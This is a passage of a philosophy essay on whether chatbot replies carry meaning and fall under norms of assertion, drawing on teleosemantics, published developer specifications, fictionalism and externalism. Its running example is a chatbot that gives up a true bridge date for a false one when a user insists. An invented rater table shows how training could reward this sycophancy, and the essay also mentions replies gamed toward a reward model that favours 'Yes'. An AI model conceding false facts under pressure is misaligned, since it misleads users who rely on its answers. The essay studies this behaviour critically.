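According to teleosemantic theories, which explained the toad's mistake about the pellet, content depends on function, and function depends on what selection favoured in the past. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applies this to language as well as to minds. On her account, people keep copying a form of words because earlier uses had effects that served both speakers and hearers. People keep making statements about dates, for example, because these often give hearers true beliefs. If they rarely did, hearers would stop believing them and speakers would have little reason to make them.

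A function can set a standard that most performances fail to meet. Millikan's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg although very few ever do. The dispositional theories lacked this kind of standard, under which the usual result can be incorrect.

Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that language models use words meaningfully. He thinks others have applied the wrong kind of theory by asking whether models meet the conditions for having contentful mental states. The meanings of words depend on a language that already exists, so a model could fail those conditions and still use words with their ordinary meanings. He reaches a similar but more limited result with Gareth Evans's account of names. A model can use a name, but it cannot fill the role of the people who know the thing named and supply others with information about it.

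On this approach, the bridge reply involves two functions that can conflict. The function of the sentence "The bridge opened in 1934" is to give hearers a true belief about a bridge, because that is why people make such statements. The chatbot's habit of producing the sentence after a user insists was formed in training, so it may have a different function. Similarly, a swindler uses sentences whose function is to inform, but he uses them for his own purpose.

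What the habit's function is depends on what the raters rewarded. Suppose that they compared 1,000 pairs of replies, each containing one true date and one false date, with these invented results:

| What the user said | Pairs | Raters preferred the true date | Raters preferred the false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no opinion | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Insisted on the false date | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Always giving the true date would match the raters' preference in 895 pairs, while giving it unless the user insists on another date would match in 915 (855 + 60). Training that followed these ratings closely would therefore favour the second habit, even though the raters preferred the truth almost nine times out of ten.

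The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selecting a thing from selecting it *for* a particular property. If a toy's sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, the toy selects green balls. But it selects them *for* being small, since their colour makes no difference to whether they fall through. In our table, truth usually made the difference when the user had no opinion, and agreement usually did when the user insisted, so training seems to have selected for both.

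Function may therefore not explain why accepting 1934 was an error. If one mechanism in the chatbot retrieves dates and another makes it defer to insistent users, each may have done what training selected it to do. The reply would then be false but not a malfunction. A teleosemantic theorist could respond that deferring was only a side effect of a general tendency to be helpful, but she would need evidence that the raters rewarded helpfulness in these pairs, and not agreement itself.

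Raters may also have rewarded something more superficial. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. A chatbot might answer "Yes, it's Q", because the model that scores its replies gives higher scores to those with the word "Yes", whatever comes after it. In our example, the chatbot would say "Yes, it opened in 1932" to a user who had just suggested 1934. The function of this habit would then be neither to tell the truth nor to agree with the user.

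Sober's test gives a partial answer to the gerrymandering objection. Every reply that raters rewarded for being true also fits the function "give the true date until 2040, and a false one after that". But the cut-off made no difference to any of their choices, so we can explain the ratings without it. This is a good reason to ignore artificial functions, although it relies on a preference for simpler explanations, as does Lewis's claim that addition is more natural than quus. The test is less useful for choosing between truth and agreement, because both affected the ratings. The norms involved are then largely those of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions.

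### What developers say they want

If a chatbot gave in to users, its developer would probably call this a fault, even if training had rewarded it. Some developers now publish their standards. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, describes how the company's models should behave and whose instructions come first when they conflict. It tells models not to be sycophantic, and says that the facts in an answer should not change with the way a user phrases a question.

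Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining the company's reasons than on fixed rules. Under it, Claude should not tell even white lies, and should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. These standards apply only to sincere assertions, so a false sentence is not a lie if it appears in a role-play the user has set up or a persuasive essay the user has asked for.

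Under the Model Spec's rule, the second bridge reply is a failure whatever the chatbot believed, because the date changed when the user pressed. Under the constitution, the verdict depends on what the chatbot believed and whether it was speaking sincerely. If it still believed the 1932 date and was speaking sincerely, it lied. If it had changed its mind, it was honest but too easily persuaded. If it was playing an agreeable character at the user's request, the rule about lying doesn't apply. Applying the constitution therefore requires choosing between the same three readings that we could not choose between before, and the constitution gives no way to do so.

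A published specification can make a norm apply to a chatbot's replies, rather than only record a wish, because users can rely on it and complain when the product falls short. In this respect it is more like an advertisement than a private hope. Someone who privately hopes that her cat will fetch the newspaper has not created a standard that the cat fails. But if a manufacturer advertises a thermometer as accurate to half a degree, a reading that is two degrees out is wrong by that standard, even if the thermometer's design could never have met it.

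The document gives us a norm for assessing the replies, and the company is answerable for meeting it. This doesn't show that the chatbot follows the norm. For the chatbot to follow it, the document would have to help explain the replies, for example because the developer rewarded replies that complied with it. We would then have to ask what training selected for, which may differ from what the document says.

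Chatbot developers also have less control over particular sentences than the makers of older systems did. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with a bank's form letters and with programs that turn a weather simulation into a written forecast. Engineers decided what information those programs should express and how, so the text got its meaning from their intentions. Nobody at the developer decided that the chatbot should say anything about this bridge. A specification therefore can't fix what a sentence means, and can only set a general standard for sentences that already have a meaning.

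Like every explicit rule, the specification needs interpreting, for example to decide what counts as a "sincere assertion". But its authors can say what they meant, and revise the text if a reading of it surprises them. This makes a developer's norms easier to find out than norms that must be inferred from behaviour alone. A user who prefers other norms is still free to judge the chatbot by those.

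### When does a chatbot assert something?

People's statements are subject to norms partly because they are assertions. If the chatbot's reply that the bridge opened in 1934 were also an assertion, the norms of assertion would apply to it whatever the developer wanted. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) say that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They think a model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, but one further trained to be correct may meet it.

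*Chatting with Bots* sets out what they mean by being open to sanctions:

- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Chatbots meet the first condition, since we can record how often they get dates right. Butlin and Viebahn accept that some may meet the second, because human judgements of their credibility shape them in training. They argue that current chatbots fail the third, because nothing is good or bad for them. To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. The thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because it loses nothing when we stop trusting it.

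The third condition adds something missing from Lauer's broad notion of punishment, but it might exclude too much. A dying man who names his murderer has nothing to lose by a false accusation, yet he still makes an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is the kind of creature that can be harmed by losing credibility, even if he won't live long enough for that to happen. Their condition would then concern what kind of thing the speaker is, and someone could accept that chatbots are the wrong kind but still want to call their replies right or wrong.

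*Chatting with Bots* argues for a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. When a toddler who has been asked about her day says "zoo!", she may understand little of what assertion involves, but she is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. The paper calls this proto-assertion and argues that chatbots do it too. They meet some of the conditions for assertion fully and others in part, as when a chatbot responds to correction but has nothing to lose. Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees. The middle position describes the evidence well but leaves open how strictly the norms of assertion apply to a proto-assertion. For example, we correct a toddler who says "zoo!" after a trip to the farm, but we don't accuse her of lying.

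We also need to know what the norms of assertion are, and philosophers disagree about this. The table applies four common proposals to the bridge example, assuming the second reply was an assertion of some kind.

| Rule: assert something only if... | It still believed 1932 and conceded | It changed its mind |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | Broken | Broken |
| You know it | Broken | Broken |
| Your evidence justifies it | Depends on whether the user's insistence is good evidence | The same |
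| You believe it | Broken | Kept |

The way people criticise one another's statements fits more than one of these rules, so a mild form of the gerrymandering objection still applies. People often challenge a false statement but excuse the speaker if she had good reason to believe it. We could say that she broke the truth rule but had an excuse, or that she followed a rule about evidence and was unlucky. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, lists further versions and suggests asking whether a machine-learning system could follow each one.

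*Assertion and Belief* (2026) examines which rule language models attribute to other speakers by comparing their expectations of a speaker called Robin with several candidate rules. In one case, Robin believes that a skywalk is not safe, although her evidence suggests that it is. Almost all the models treated it as possible for her to say that it is not safe, which fits the rule about belief and not the one about evidence. This doesn't show that the models apply the same rule to their own replies, or that English speakers do.

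Sometimes a person or organisation takes responsibility for a system's outputs. *Chatting with Bots* discusses a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and implicitly endorses whatever the system writes. If a city council put the bridge chatbot on its website and told visitors to rely on it, we could hold the council responsible for the accuracy of the dates. The council's norms would apply even if the chatbot could not assert anything. But this covers only cases where someone has endorsed the system's outputs.

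Whether we use the word "assertion" may also matter less than it seems. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that we could call a language model's speech "quasi-assertion" if it doesn't meet our definition of assertion. The paper quotes an argument about an airport announcement, from which passengers learn the same thing whether an employee or a computer makes it. A definition alone doesn't show that the two announcements differ as sources of knowledge. If a false date from a chatbot misleads a user just as one from a librarian would, the user has a reason to judge the chatbot's statement by its truth, whichever term we use.

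### Playing along with a pretence

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, but thinks they are meaningful in a game of make-believe. In such a game, a prop determines what the players should imagine. A banana can serve on stage as the weapon that kills Caesar, even though the farmer who grew it didn't intend that. In the same way, the text on the screen directs us to imagine that someone has answered our question.

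Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, in the 1960s. He said his secretary had watched him write the program, but asked him to leave the room when she tried it. Weizenbaum worried that such programs could delude ordinary people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at a play. If she had believed the program was a person, we would expect her to worry about switching it off at night.

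A pretence can still teach us about the world. Mallory's simplest example is a pocket calculator, which we treat as answering our questions although it knows nothing about numbers. Its marks reliably correspond to the results of sums, so we can learn the results by keeping up the pretence. Which pretence we adopt depends on our question. If we turn the calculator upside down to spell words, the same marks mean something else.

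Fictionalism therefore makes the standard depend on which game we are playing. The chatbot got the date wrong if we pretend it is a reference librarian, but behaved perfectly if we pretend it is a courtier. The transcript fits both games, so gerrymandering returns, and the users settle it by deciding what to pretend. A user who wants to know when the bridge opened can also apply a standard outside the game, which is whether the chatbot is a reliable instrument for finding out. If it changes its answer whenever he insists, it is unreliable, like a thermometer that shows whatever temperature we expect.

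This account suits someone who knows how chatbots work and talks to one as if it were a person. It suits our user less well if he sincerely believes that the chatbot has confirmed his date. Mallory accepts that some people are deluded about chatbots rather than pretending. But the fiction can't supply a norm for those people's conversations, because they haven't accepted the rules of any game. *Chatting with Bots* also objects that fictionalism treats chatbots and calculators as different only in how well they serve as props. Evidence about models' internal representations suggests that a chatbot is closer to a speaker than a calculator is.

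Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a similar explanation of why outputs seem meaningful, and add advice about choosing an interpretation. If we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it mentions bats, they say we should take "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading is the most likely to teach us something. They think the norms behind this interpretation are entirely ours, and that choosing it doesn't show us what the chatbot meant.

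### Contents unlike ours

All of these proposals apply categories developed for people, which Cappelen and Dever think is a mistake. They start from externalism, the view that what words and thoughts are about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, someone who has only read that "Peano" proved a certain theorem can refer to Peano, even if Gödel actually proved it. Theories of human reference usually explain this by her intention to use the name as others do. Cappelen and Dever propose removing such features from externalism if they are specific to how humans happen to refer.

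In the version that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, a system can refer to an object if the object is the main cause of a body of information that the system received in training. Suppose two towns each have a bridge called Northbridge, and the training text includes 900 passages that people wrote about the first and 100 that they wrote about the second. If the system combines these passages into one body of information, its "Northbridge" refers to the first bridge. A user in the second town could then ask about his local bridge and get an answer that is true of the first bridge instead.

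Hattiangadi and Schoubye see this as a problem. They imagine a system that tells a man called Muhammad his credit score, but its use of the name refers to a famous boxer because most of the training text containing the name was about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could reply that the system may keep separate bodies of information about people who share a name. This is possible, since current models represent the same word differently in different contexts, but researchers would have to show that a model keeps the two men apart. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's deeper objection is that a thing can be caused by something without referring to it. Smoke from a fire darkens a wall, but the wall doesn't refer to the fire. A causal theory needs a further condition for reference that doesn't rely on the human attitudes the theory was supposed to avoid.

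In a later book, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the stronger claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with its own beliefs and desires. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's states could get their content from several sources, including its training data, its error signals and the quantity that training reduces. Some of these sources have no close human equivalent. The resulting contents could also differ from ours, so that no English word expresses exactly what a state represents. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what an intention to communicate would be in such a system.

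An AI system could quite plausibly have foreign contents. A network that learned from ratings might have a state that groups dates in a way no person would, perhaps by how users react to them. Suppose that when the chatbot writes "1934", its state represents the date that will end the dispute. Judged by that content, the state is correct, because the user stops arguing. An interpreter who took the reply to be about the bridge's date would be imposing a human category on the state.

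But if we can choose freely among ways of getting content, we can find one on which almost any state is correct. One choice makes what a state represents depend on the error signal, and another makes it depend on the training text. This is the gerrymandering objection again, applied to theories of content. Cappelen and Dever can limit the choice by fixing a principle in advance, as they do with the main cause of a body of information. They would then need a reason to prefer that principle for machines, beyond its giving the right results for people.

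Even a well-supported claim about foreign contents would concern the chatbot's internal states, not the sentence on the screen. Mallory points out that a parrot's brain may represent things although its speech means nothing, so what a system represents can differ from what its output means. Conversely, the chatbot's output is an English sentence about a bridge even if its internal state represents whatever date will satisfy the user. The user reads only the sentence, and if he copies 1934 into a guidebook, the guidebook will be wrong about the bridge.
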